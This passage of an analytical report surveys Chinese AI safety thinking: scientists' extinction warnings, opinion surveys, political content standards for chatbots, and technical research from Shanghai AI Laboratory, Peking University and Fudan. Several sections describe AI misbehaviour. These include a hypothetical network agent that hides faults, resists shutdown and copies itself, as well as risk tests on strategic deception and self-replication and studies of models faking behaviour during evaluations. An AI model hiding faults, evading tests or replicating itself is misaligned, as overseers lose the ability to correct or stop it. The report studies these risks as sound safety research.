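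Other proposals are easier to check because they concern resources. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), the investor Lee Kai-Fu suggested in November 2023 that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety, and Zhang Yaqin suggested devoting 10% of capital to it. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studied how models make decisions, estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not find enough funding. He was also unsure that the work would help his career. His case fits Zhou's complaint, though it is one researcher's experience from nearly three years ago.

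### Extinction and coexistence

Zeng Yi takes the bleakest view of the long term. He told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he repeated the warning in July 2026 at the World Peace Forum in Beijing and said that people must not forget their responsibility to control AI. By then he held a chair at Renmin University and headed an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing.

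In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng describes AGI as a versatile tool and superintelligence as something like a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people could not follow. He considers failed alignment and loss of control the central risks, because a small mismatch with human values could become catastrophic in a highly capable system. He also expects the usual method of training models on people's ratings of their answers to fail with superintelligence.

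In the 2021 survey, Zeng and Sun defined superintelligence by ability alone. The newer description adds consciousness, but the argument does not depend on it. A system with the wrong goals and enough power could cause a disaster without being conscious, and a conscious system might be harmless.

Zeng compares people to ants to explain why superintelligence might not care about people. People do not treat other forms of life kindly, so he asks why a superintelligence should treat people any better. The comparison is imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike people, would have developers who try to choose what it values. Zeng would presumably answer that they do not know how. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he said in April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, that there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe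 enough to rule out catastrophe.

Zeng nevertheless hopes that people and AGI can coexist. The slides for his *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* describe AGI and superintelligence as members of a shared society, and he would like them to develop their own empathy and altruism instead of merely following rules. His own evidence complicates this hope, because if models already hide misconduct during tests, people would find it hard to tell real altruism from a convincing imitation. Zeng does not claim to have solved this problem, and he concludes that it would be better to slow down.

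In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily (translated by Pekingnology, 2026), Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua, divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. He called loss of control the most concerning and said that we must avoid reaching a stage where AI keeps improving itself without any human engineers. Zhipu's plans for recursive self-improvement point towards that stage, although its engineers remain involved for now.

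Other Chinese scholars are wary of the terms used to discuss these risks. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents its companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The commentary may be right about who gains from such talk, but it doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

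### The open letters and their Chinese signatories

Some Chinese scientists have put their names to public demands. The table lists prominent signatories of three international statements and is not complete.

| Statement | Date | Main demand | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
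| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Zeng Yi, Zhang Yaqin, Zhan Xianyuan |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Peng Zhang |

Logogram names Huang as a signatory of the pause letter, and MIRI names Zeng. The names for the May 2023 statement come from the list of the American organisation that issued it, the Center for AI Safety. Zhan is an assistant professor at Tsinghua.

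Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang Yaqin had signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. Yao, also at Tsinghua, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the statement and the pause letter, listed Peng Zhang among the company executives who signed. Zhipu's chief executive has that name, but the list does not give an employer. Zeng discussed the statement sympathetically in his interview, though he does not mention signing it in China Daily's excerpts.

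These demands differ a great deal. A scientist can call preventing extinction a priority without accepting any limit on research, and someone who wants to ban superintelligence may still want AGI. Huang and Yao have also signed joint statements with foreign scientists through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

### Public statements and private beliefs

Scientists in China who want to keep their influence generally avoid contradicting the Party in public, and officials may ask prominent scientists to repeat a message. Logogram argues that scientists still have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Most of the remarks it collected were in Chinese, and many came from speeches that were given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners about China's concern for safety.

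The date of a warning helps in judging it, because recent warnings may repeat the official position. According to Reuters in NDTV's *Explained*, an official Chinese framework first described a future loss of control in September 2024, and Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Researchers who raised the danger earlier had no such position to repeat. Fang Binxing, a network-security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. The paper by Liu and colleagues appeared in 2021.

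Speakers now risk very little by giving such warnings, as the engineer Wu Hequan did in his interview for China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Xue's interview is full of praise for Xi and the Party, but it is more informative because he goes beyond the official phrase and names a particular kind of research to avoid. Gao's remark that development comes first calls for the same caution as the warnings, since it also matches national policy.

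A speaker's interests also affect how much weight a statement deserves. Huang's signature on the pause letter has some weight because BAAI was itself known for building large models. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he gains if people worry about safety. Logogram also suspects that some experts, most likely those whose interest in the risks is recent and slight, speak up partly to join an international circle of far-sighted scientists. How a laboratory spends its money is a better test of concern, and by that test Zhou's looks more substantial than Huang's.

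A single quotation can make a researcher seem more worried or more optimistic than he is. Four months after newspapers reported that Zhang Yaqin had signed the superintelligence statement, the World Internet Conference (2026) relayed his prediction that people might work only two days a week in about ten years, without lower pay. He also expected robots to outnumber people. These predictions are consistent with signing the statement, because household and factory robots do not need to be superintelligent, but someone who had seen only the interview would think he was optimistic and had no worries.

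Collections of quotations can also be skewed by how the quotations were selected. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection is evidence that influential people in China hold such views, but not of how common the views are. They write that a minority of scholars acknowledge existential risks.

### What surveys found

Surveys of less prominent people partly fill this gap, though none of the following used a random sample of the population.

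Zeng and Sun's 2021 anonymous online survey had 13 questions. They shared it largely through WeChat group chats and posts to their contacts, and received 1,032 valid responses out of 1,049. About 29% came from AI scholars and developers, 27% from people in other natural sciences, 5% from scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest from people in other professions. The sample probably overrepresents people connected to the researchers or to AI.

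Of the respondents, 77.13% thought that strong AI should be developed and 68.41% thought that it posed an existential risk. If everybody answered both questions, at least 45.5% (77.13 + 68.41 − 100) held both views.

Zeng and Sun probably calculated both percentages from the whole sample of 1,032, because the percentages match 796 and 706 people to two decimal places. If so, at least 470 people gave both answers, no matter how many others left one blank. Respondents could skip questions, and this calculation would be weaker if each percentage covered only those who answered.

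The 63 respondents with honours from leading Chinese AI and computing bodies had similar opinions. About 79% of them wanted strong AI and 72% saw an existential risk. When people taking the survey described the risks in their own words, their most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable.

About 89% of the survey's respondents thought strong AI would arrive at some point. This figure has caused confusion. It is not a forecast for 2120 or any other year, because Zeng and Sun obtained it by adding up every answer that gave a time, including "after 2120", which has no upper limit. The most popular single answer was 2050.

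Zeng and Sun nevertheless compared their total with a foreign survey in which the 90% mark for AI experts fell in 2109, and inferred that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later. The two figures are not comparable, because only the foreign figure is tied to a particular year. Corvino and Li later made a larger error, reporting that around 90% of the Chinese respondents expected strong AI only after 2120.

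Days after the pause letter appeared, Zeng and colleagues ran a second survey for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and Zeng's own centre. By 4 April 2023 they had 566 anonymous responses from most Chinese provinces. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nearly 6% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models. About 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect.

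Among people who worked on large models, opposition to a pause rose to about 46%. But 81% of the same group, and 91% of all respondents, wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services. The framework was much easier to accept because the proposal did not specify what it would require, whereas a pause would have stopped some of the respondents' own work.

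*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) found far less fear of extinction. In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students, split almost equally between Tsinghua and Peking universities. They recruited participants through online forums open only to each university's students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan. When students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed.

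The students' ranking shows which dangers they thought more likely than others, but not how likely they thought each one was. They ranked AI last, as did adults in the United States when an American research group asked them nearly the same question. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

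The drop from 68% in 2021 to 17% in 2024 does not show that opinion changed. The 2021 question was about the dangers of strong AI, so respondents could assume that such AI existed. The 2024 question was about AI in general, and only half the students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than people. Those who thought it never would had little reason to fear extinction. The two samples also differed in age and occupation.

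The students were optimistic overall, since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. More opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months (43%) than supported one (35%). Most (85%) wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li caution that the last two answers match the government's position. The students had given their WeChat identities to receive payment, which may have discouraged dissent even though the published responses were anonymous.

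All these samples are too old to measure opinion in late 2026. The 2021 respondents had never used ChatGPT, and only about 5% of the honoured scholars thought autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030. Even the students answered before agents could complete long software projects and Chinese leaders began speaking openly about losing control of AI. Xue said in July 2026 that Chinese attitudes to AI were still among the most positive in the world, but he gave no figures.

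The older survey answers are still useful because they show what people thought before the official language changed. In 2021, most respondents in a large, technically minded sample already believed strong AI could threaten human existence, three years before the first official framework described a loss of control. Few concluded that nobody should build it. In 2023, respondents were divided over a pause, but most agreed on mandatory rules.

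## Whose values: ethical principles, political content and machine values

In Chinese writing on AI, "values" can mean ethical principles for the people who build a system, political and moral limits on its output, or the system's own motives. A system can be acceptable in one of these senses but not in another.

### From the Beijing principles to national ones

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Zeng Yi led the drafting. Leading universities and CASIA endorsed the text. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) reports that an industry alliance including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed it.

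The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contain 15 short clauses on research, use and governance. One tells developers to respect human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". The last encourages continuous research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence but does not say what a developer should do if that research finds a serious danger. TechNode (2019) thought the principles had more substance than those of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, partly because they acknowledged these risks. It also noted that they lacked concrete steps.

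In June 2019 a national expert committee published eight principles of its own. New America's *Translation* lists Zeng, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen among its members. In the English text from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), the committee asks for AI that is controllable and easier to audit, and for research into the risks of a "higher level of AI". The text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, although Zeng had mentioned both a few weeks earlier. The vaguer phrase may have been easier for a national committee to accept.

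### Who reviews a research project

Ethics review gives principles like these some practical force. In 2023 ten bodies, including the science ministry and the military's science commission, issued review rules for every field of science. The rules require an organisation working on AI to have an ethics committee if its research touches on sensitive areas. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other departments added trial measures specifically for AI.

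The AI measures cover research and development that may threaten human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation, states that every university, institute and company developing AI must set up a committee. The requirement in the measures is a little narrower, because it refers back to the 2023 rule about sensitive areas.

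Before work begins, the project leader submits a plan that describes the algorithms, data and intended users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. To assess controllability, they ask whether the system can cope with extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the developers have a plan for monitoring it. According to MIIT's explanation of the measures, the reviewers may approve the project, return it for revision and another review, or reject it.

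| Project | Who reviews it | Usual time limit | Follow-up review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday level of risk, or a small change to an approved plan | At least two committee members | Not fixed nationally | The committee decides |
| Other projects with ethical risks | The organisation's committee or an outside service centre | 30 days | Within 12 months |
| Projects on a national list | The same body, then experts convened by a ministry or province | 30 days more for the experts | Within 6 months |
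| Projects in a public emergency | The committee or service centre | 72 hours in total | As above |

The national list has three entries: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks. AGI and recursive self-improvement are not on the list. A laboratory training an agent to do AI research could argue that none of the entries applies, though the ministries may extend the list at any time.

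A listed project is exempt from the expert stage if it already needs registration or approval under the rules for generative AI and those rules make ethical compliance a condition. MIIT says this is meant to spare companies extra work. For a chatbot, the CAC's filing process, which concentrates on content, could replace the experts' second review of whether people can control the system.

Geopolitechs compares the scheme to the continuing supervision of medicines. The comparison fits the written rules better than how they have been applied so far. In May 2026 the government was only starting a pilot in selected provinces, partly to help organisations set up their committees, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Most projects also depend on a committee inside the organisation proposing them.

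Ethics review also has a political side. CSET's introduction to a translated draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes their purpose as protecting both human life and the "Communist Party-led social order". The final measures use the milder phrase "public order", but the list's entry on public opinion gives CSET's interpretation some support.

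### What a chatbot must say and refuse

Political limits are much more explicit in the rules for generative AI. The binding measures date from 2023, and technical documents from TC260 supply the practical detail, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains. That detail is now in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Peking University and CASIA helped to draft it. The standard is only recommended, but in practice the CAC expects models to meet it.

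An appendix lists the standard's 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values". Incitement to subvert state power is listed first, and the others include terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine risks concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven harms to individuals such as defamation or loss of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

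The rules apply to the training data as well as the answers. A developer must reject a source if more than 5% of the sampled material is illegal or "unhealthy". Testers ask the finished model at least 1,000 questions from the developer's question bank, which must cover all 31 risks and change every month. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

A separate test measures refusals. It uses one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss China in acceptable terms rather than avoid politics altogether.

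It is uncertain how carefully companies follow these requirements. CSET (2025) doubted that they would heed every one while rushing to release new models. Enforcement has since intensified, mainly over the labelling of AI-made material, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

Newer rules cover an answer's effect on the user as well as its content. Since 15 July 2026, services that imitate a human personality may not encourage self-harm, create emotional dependence that distorts real relationships, or manipulate users into irrational decisions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The draft rules had also required all content to conform to core socialist values, according to Picozza's *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026).

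### The charge that "AI safety" means political control

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that foreign researchers are too quick to see a shared concern when Chinese companies promise "AI safety". In his view, the Chinese concept puts the regime's political security first. He accepts that scientists are right to discuss catastrophic risks across borders, but thinks some of what China calls safe is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

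Colville cites sample questions co-written by a body that helped draft the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights is a possible threat to state power, and academic research and public art are possible forms of extremism. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models included praise for the government's cultural work but no programmes. The response from Alibaba's model included some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu's response to a question about democratisation in Taiwan was that no such process existed.

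A few questions to three chatbots cannot show how often Chinese models behave like this, and the samples are not part of the standard. The standard's keyword minimums are better evidence for Colville's view. It requires at least 200 filter keywords for each risk to core socialist values but only 100 for each kind of discrimination, and it sets no minimum for the other groups of risks. Still, most of the 31 risks would be familiar to a regulator in a democracy, so the list covers more than political censorship.

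Other Chinese documents do name loss of control. National ethical norms from 2021 give people the right to halt an AI system at any time and require that AI always remain under human control. In April 2025 CCID, a research institute linked to MIIT, listed loss of control among five ethical risks of AI, and TC260's risk framework also covers it. These documents are good evidence that Chinese officials use "safety" to mean more than obedience to the Party.

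The 2021 norms are a weaker answer than the content standard to Colville's point about what companies must do. The norms set out a right without a test for it, whereas the standard has question banks, pass marks and a regulator that expects the results. None of the standard's 31 risks concerns a model's own goals. Chinese officials evidently worry about more than political content, but they have only learned to measure content.

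### Values inside the machine

In BIGAI's design, the V system makes values the source of an agent's behaviour. Hannas and colleagues quote Zhu Songchun contrasting this "value-driven" design with today's "data-driven" models. His test has five levels of value, which range from an agent's basic concern for itself, through more advanced self-regarding and social values, to the values of a group.

Part of Zhu's argument for this is that people must recognise a system's values as well as trust its ability, because trust between people rests on shared values. Developers usually adjust a language model's answers after training, and a correction in one situation may not carry over to another. Hannas and colleagues cite a study in which a model made different ethical choices when researchers described the same dilemma in different languages.

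A separate value system might not solve this. *Position Paper* (2025), which discusses what people can expect from AGI agents, argues that values have to shape every part of an agent, including how it perceives a situation and which actions it considers. It warns that alignment added afterwards may leave harmful tendencies dormant. This supports Zhu's criticism of language models, but it is also a problem for his own design, because an agent with good values could still do harm if the rest of the system misinterpreted the situation.

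Hannas and colleagues think the work serves the state. They argue that China's leaders fear large models because nobody can fully predict or censor them, and that an AGI driven by "socialist Party values" would reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". In the passages they quote, however, Zhu speaks of human values, the national economy and people's livelihood. Their inference that he means Party values is plausible for a state-backed institute. Explicit values are easier to inspect and replace, which would appeal to both safety researchers and censors.

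Zeng's theory fits their reading less well. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that people should shape a common set of values with a superintelligence rather than simply impose their own, which they may have to change. The principles they review even include respecting an AI's privacy. Beijing's city government appears to have paid for this work through a major science project, but it is hard to see how values open to renegotiation with machines would preserve Party ideology forever.

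The plan combines outside supervision with motives that develop inside the system. Automated tools would look for conflicts between the AI's values and people's, explain their causes and correct them, while people kept the final decision. Zeng and colleagues stress that watching the system's behaviour is not enough, because it might only pretend to be aligned. To develop its own motives, the AI would first acquire a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and finally to care about their interests as it does about its own. Developers would have to start early, as with a child, while they could still control the system.

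Zeng and colleagues recognize that an AI that understands people's minds can be better at both helping and deceiving them, so they want supervision as well as empathy. Their evidence for the inner route is slight. They cite two earlier studies, by members of the same team, in which agents with a form of artificial empathy put others first when interests conflicted. They also rely on an account of how morality evolved in mammals, a history that machines will not have.

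Mutual alignment is not a purely Chinese idea. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, also describes alignment as a two-way process that has to continue throughout a system's life. Zeng and colleagues go further, because they expect a superintelligence to have good reason to abandon conventional human values. Expecting values to change makes failure hard to recognise. If a persuasive AI gradually changed what people wanted until they agreed with it, the result would look like successful co-alignment. Leaving the final decision to people is only a partial safeguard, since the AI would have influenced them. Zeng and colleagues admit that harmony is not guaranteed.

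### An obedient model with a harmful goal

Suppose a company trains an agent to keep a computer network running and rewards it for every hour without interruption. The agent comes to treat being switched off as a failure. It hides faults from the engineers and copies itself to other machines, but its language is always polite, lawful and politically acceptable.

This agent could get full marks on the content test, because the questions concern what a model says and the agent says nothing forbidden. If the company used the agent only internally, the standard would not apply, because it covers services to the public. The required search for backdoors might not help either, since a backdoor is usually a hidden trigger that somebody has planted, and nobody planted this goal. The pass mark also shows that the test was designed for a different kind of harm. A model can pass with up to 100 unacceptable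 answers to 1,000 questions. A regulator might tolerate that rate for offensive remarks, but even one successful escape could be too many.

Conversely, a model that gave a student an accurate account of Taiwan's democratisation might fail the content test, even though it did what its user wanted and pursued no goal of its own. Content safety and alignment are therefore separate properties, though developers use some of the same tools for both, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

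Ethics review addresses the problem more directly, because the reviewers would ask whether engineers could intervene. But they would be reviewing a plan, and the agent acquired its goal later, during training. The next review might be a year away. The project's leader has a duty to report new risks before then, but can do so only if somebody notices them.

BIGAI's approach addresses the agent's goal. If the agent valued honesty and the engineers' authority more than an unbroken service, it would report the faults and accept being switched off. Somebody would first have to get that ranking right, and BIGAI's test would have to detect any error in it from the agent's behavior. This agent, however, has learned to behave well in front of people. Zeng's proposal is the only one of these that plans for such concealment, but it depends on tools for finding a hidden goal inside the system, which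 Zeng and colleagues say researchers still need to build.

### If the state chooses the values

If the technical problem were solved, an AGI would reliably hold the values its makers intend. Even people who reject those values would benefit in one way, because a system outside anyone's control could harm supporters and opponents of the government alike. But who chooses the values matters more as the method for instilling them becomes more reliable.

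When a chatbot today withholds a list of programmes, as it did when Colville asked about Uyghur culture, the user can look elsewhere. An AGI that handled school admissions, grants and local administration could act on the same judgement by refusing an application or alerting the police. Human officials sometimes look away, disagree with an order or carry it out badly, which leaves dissenters some room that a perfectly aligned system might remove. Colville points out that one safety researcher's list of catastrophic risks includes a government's power to shape public opinion through AI.

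It is less certain that the state would want an AGI with fixed values of its own. Party policy changes, and such a system might resist instructions that reflected a new policy. Leaders may prefer a system that simply obeys them. For a dissenter, an obedient system could be better because it would change when the leadership did, or worse because it would carry out orders that a system with real moral values might refuse.

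The effects would extend beyond China. Colville put his question to DeepSeek's model through an outside provider and still received the official answer, so a model's weights can contain political limits that remain wherever it runs, although anyone with enough skill can retrain an open-weight model. Developers in other countries also choose values for people who never agreed to them. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, asked which governments and companies would set the standards for everyone else, and warned that the answer could be "might is right".

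The Chinese proposals offer dissenters little protection. The Beijing principles include respect for freedom and autonomy but no way to enforce it. Under the 2026 measures, a researcher can appeal against a rejected project and others can report violations, but neither procedure is designed for someone who objects to the values themselves. Zeng's theory includes respect for different values and rights, yet it treats humanity as one party in a negotiation with AI and does not explain how people who disagree would settle on a common position. If trust depends on shared values, as in Zhu's account, people who reject the values built into an AGI have no reason to trust it, however well it works.

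## Technical safety research: alignment, risk evaluation and testing

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to put into practice Zhou Bowen's rule that safety should advance as fast as capability. It has published a roadmap, a training method and a series of risk tests. University groups have studied narrower questions, such as why safety training wears off and whether a model can copy itself. Chinese companies publish little about how they test their models.

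### The AI-45° Law and the Causal Ladder

The AI-45° Law discourages both too little safety and too much caution. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper from Zhou's group, accepts temporary dips below the 45-degree line, arguing that only a lasting shortfall in safety raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment. It also warns that rising above the line may hold back innovation unnecessarily. Treating excess caution as a fault suits a laboratory that both builds and tests models. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, concluded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese AI was visibly below the line and that people in the field there did not much dispute it.

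The roadmap *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) sorts safety techniques into three layers called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. The idea comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished three levels of causal reasoning: noticing that two things go together, predicting what happens if somebody changes one, and imagining what would have happened if things had been different.

In the bottom layer, "approximate alignment", developers show a model examples of good answers, and it learns which kinds of answer go with which kinds of question. In the "intervenable" layer, people can correct the system more precisely, for example by rating its answers. In the "reflectable" layer, the system examines its own reasoning, predicts the consequences of its actions and keeps revising its understanding of what people value. The roadmap also distinguishes safety built into a system (endogenous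 trustworthiness) from safety provided by outside checks (exogenous trustworthiness).

Logogram questions how the roadmap assigns techniques to layers. Machine unlearning, which makes a model forget dangerous material, is in the bottom layer, while training on people's ratings is one layer up, though both often work by training the model further. Two other entries, scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers), are aims more than tools. A developer could therefore use the roadmap to classify research, but not as instructions for moving from one layer to the next.

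### SafeWork-R1

The laboratory's main attempt to build safety into a model during training is *SafeWork-R1* (2025). The researchers started with an Alibaba model that handles text and images and trained it on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which automatic verifiers scored each answer for safety, consistency with human values and factual soundness. The researchers call this staged procedure SafeLadder.

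The researchers also added checks for when the model is in use. It can search for information and reconsider its answer, a separate value model can steer it as it writes, and users can correct mistakes in its written reasoning. On safety benchmarks, the finished model scored about 47% better on average than the original Alibaba model, with no loss of general ability. They concluded that safety and capability can improve together.

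The result is good evidence against the view that safety training must make a model less useful. It is weaker evidence for the AI-45° Law, because the researchers improved an existing model and did not track safety and capability across successive generations of models. Logogram adds that the method does not obviously differ from how other companies train leading models, although Zhou presents it as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI.

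### A risk framework with red and yellow lines

In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Under the framework, an assessor considers where a model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For example, the same hacking skill is more worrying in an agent with internet access than in a model on an isolated computer.

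Each risk has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable danger. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, developers may release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework is voluntary, so the laboratory cannot enforce a suspension.

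*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these lines to recent models and found that none had crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February under the same title. The table covers six of the seven risk areas, leaving out collusion, in which several AI agents work together to obtain money or information by deception.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | February 2026 update |
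|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Green | Models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those needing long planning |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Green | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their memories and tools |
| Strategic deception | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | A little flawed training data caused wider dishonesty |
| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | New test with limited resources and threats of termination |
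| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow | Newer reasoning models were markedly more capable |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No new tests |

Liu and colleagues chose 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max, and five were American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list included no model from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad.

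The results on cyberattacks were soon out of date, which suggests that tests of one generation of models are a poor guide to the next. Liu and colleagues found that agents often succeeded at the first try or not at all, because they could not learn from an error and change their approach. Six months later NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a small company network from start to finish in one attempt out of ten. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would have been harder to attack.

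The February report also tested remedies. Having an attacking model and a defending model play repeated rounds against each other helped repair security flaws. Special training reduced the effect of manipulative arguments on a model's opinions by up to 62%. When agents had learned to exploit their scoring systems or reuse unsafe tools, reminding them to act safely gave only superficial protection. Agents that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not necessarily become less safe.

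Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring service. Its first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracked models from 15 developers in late 2025. By July 2026 the service covered 47 models and five risk areas, according to The Cognitive Revolution. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

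### Why safety training wears off

The February report found that false or harmful examples making up only 1% to 5% of the training data could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University had already proposed an explanation for this kind of fragility in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They argued that a trained model behaves somewhat like a stretched spring. Alignment pulls it away from the behaviour it learned first, and later training lets it slip back. "Resist" here describes a statistical tendency and doesn't imply that the model wishes to avoid correction.

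Developers align a model with far fewer examples than they use in pretraining, the first stage, when it learns to predict text. Ji and colleagues treated the model as a way of compressing data: the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. They then asked how a small amount of further training changes the compression of each set. Their central result depends on a ratio:

k = (size of the pretraining data) ÷ (size of the alignment data)

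Under the proof's assumptions, if pretraining used k times as much data as alignment, further training affects the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as strongly as its fit to the pretraining data. If k were a million, a small disturbance that barely affected the model's general knowledge could undo much of its alignment.

They tested this in two ways. First, they saved copies of a model at several points during alignment. Training a later copy to behave like an earlier one was easier than the reverse. Second, they gave models different amounts of training towards a goal, such as safe answers, and then trained them on the opposite. The models with more alignment lost it faster at first, but the decline slowed once their behaviour was close to what it had been after pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

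The experiments used small models by 2026 standards, and the proof simplifies how real networks store information. Developers now spend far more on the later stages of training than they did in 2024, which makes k smaller. The warning still holds for open-weight models. Because other people can retrain them, a Chinese company that aligns a model carefully before publishing its weights cannot ensure that the alignment will last.

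Other Chinese work examines the gap between a model's behaviour and its internal workings. A 2026 paper on "moral indifference", listed by The Cognitive Revolution, concerns models that comply on the surface while their internal representations remain unaligned. *Evaluation Faking* studies how models change their behaviour when they recognise a safety test. Both papers are relevant to SafeWork-R1 and the laboratory's risk reports, which depend largely on behavioural tests.

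### Fudan's self-replication tests

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that two AI systems could make working copies of themselves without human help. The system running on a Meta model succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one running on an Alibaba model succeeded in nine of ten. In 2025 the team tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves unaided, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

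A few months after that study, Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most models in the green zone for the same risk and said that none had crossed a red line. The two groups evidently used different criteria. The Fudan team treated a successful copy as enough to cross a red line. The laboratory's framework also considers the setting in which a model runs and who might misuse it, so an ability alone does not necessarily count as an intolerable danger.

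The Fudan test arguably left out most of what would make an escape difficult. The researchers gave the systems suitable tools and an environment without active defences. The models' weights were also openly available, so the systems did not need to steal them from a company. A system loose on the internet would have to find computers powerful enough to run it, pay for them or break into them, and avoid notice for a long time. Copying software is a routine task for an administrator, and a model's ability to do it does not necessarily mean that it would tend to do so.

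The tests are still useful for measuring one component of the danger, the ability to self-replicate. Several models far from the frontier already had this ability, so a safety plan cannot rely on self-replication being too difficult. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical, such as security and the cost of computing, and agents have become much better at long tasks since 2025.

### Who does the work of a safety institute

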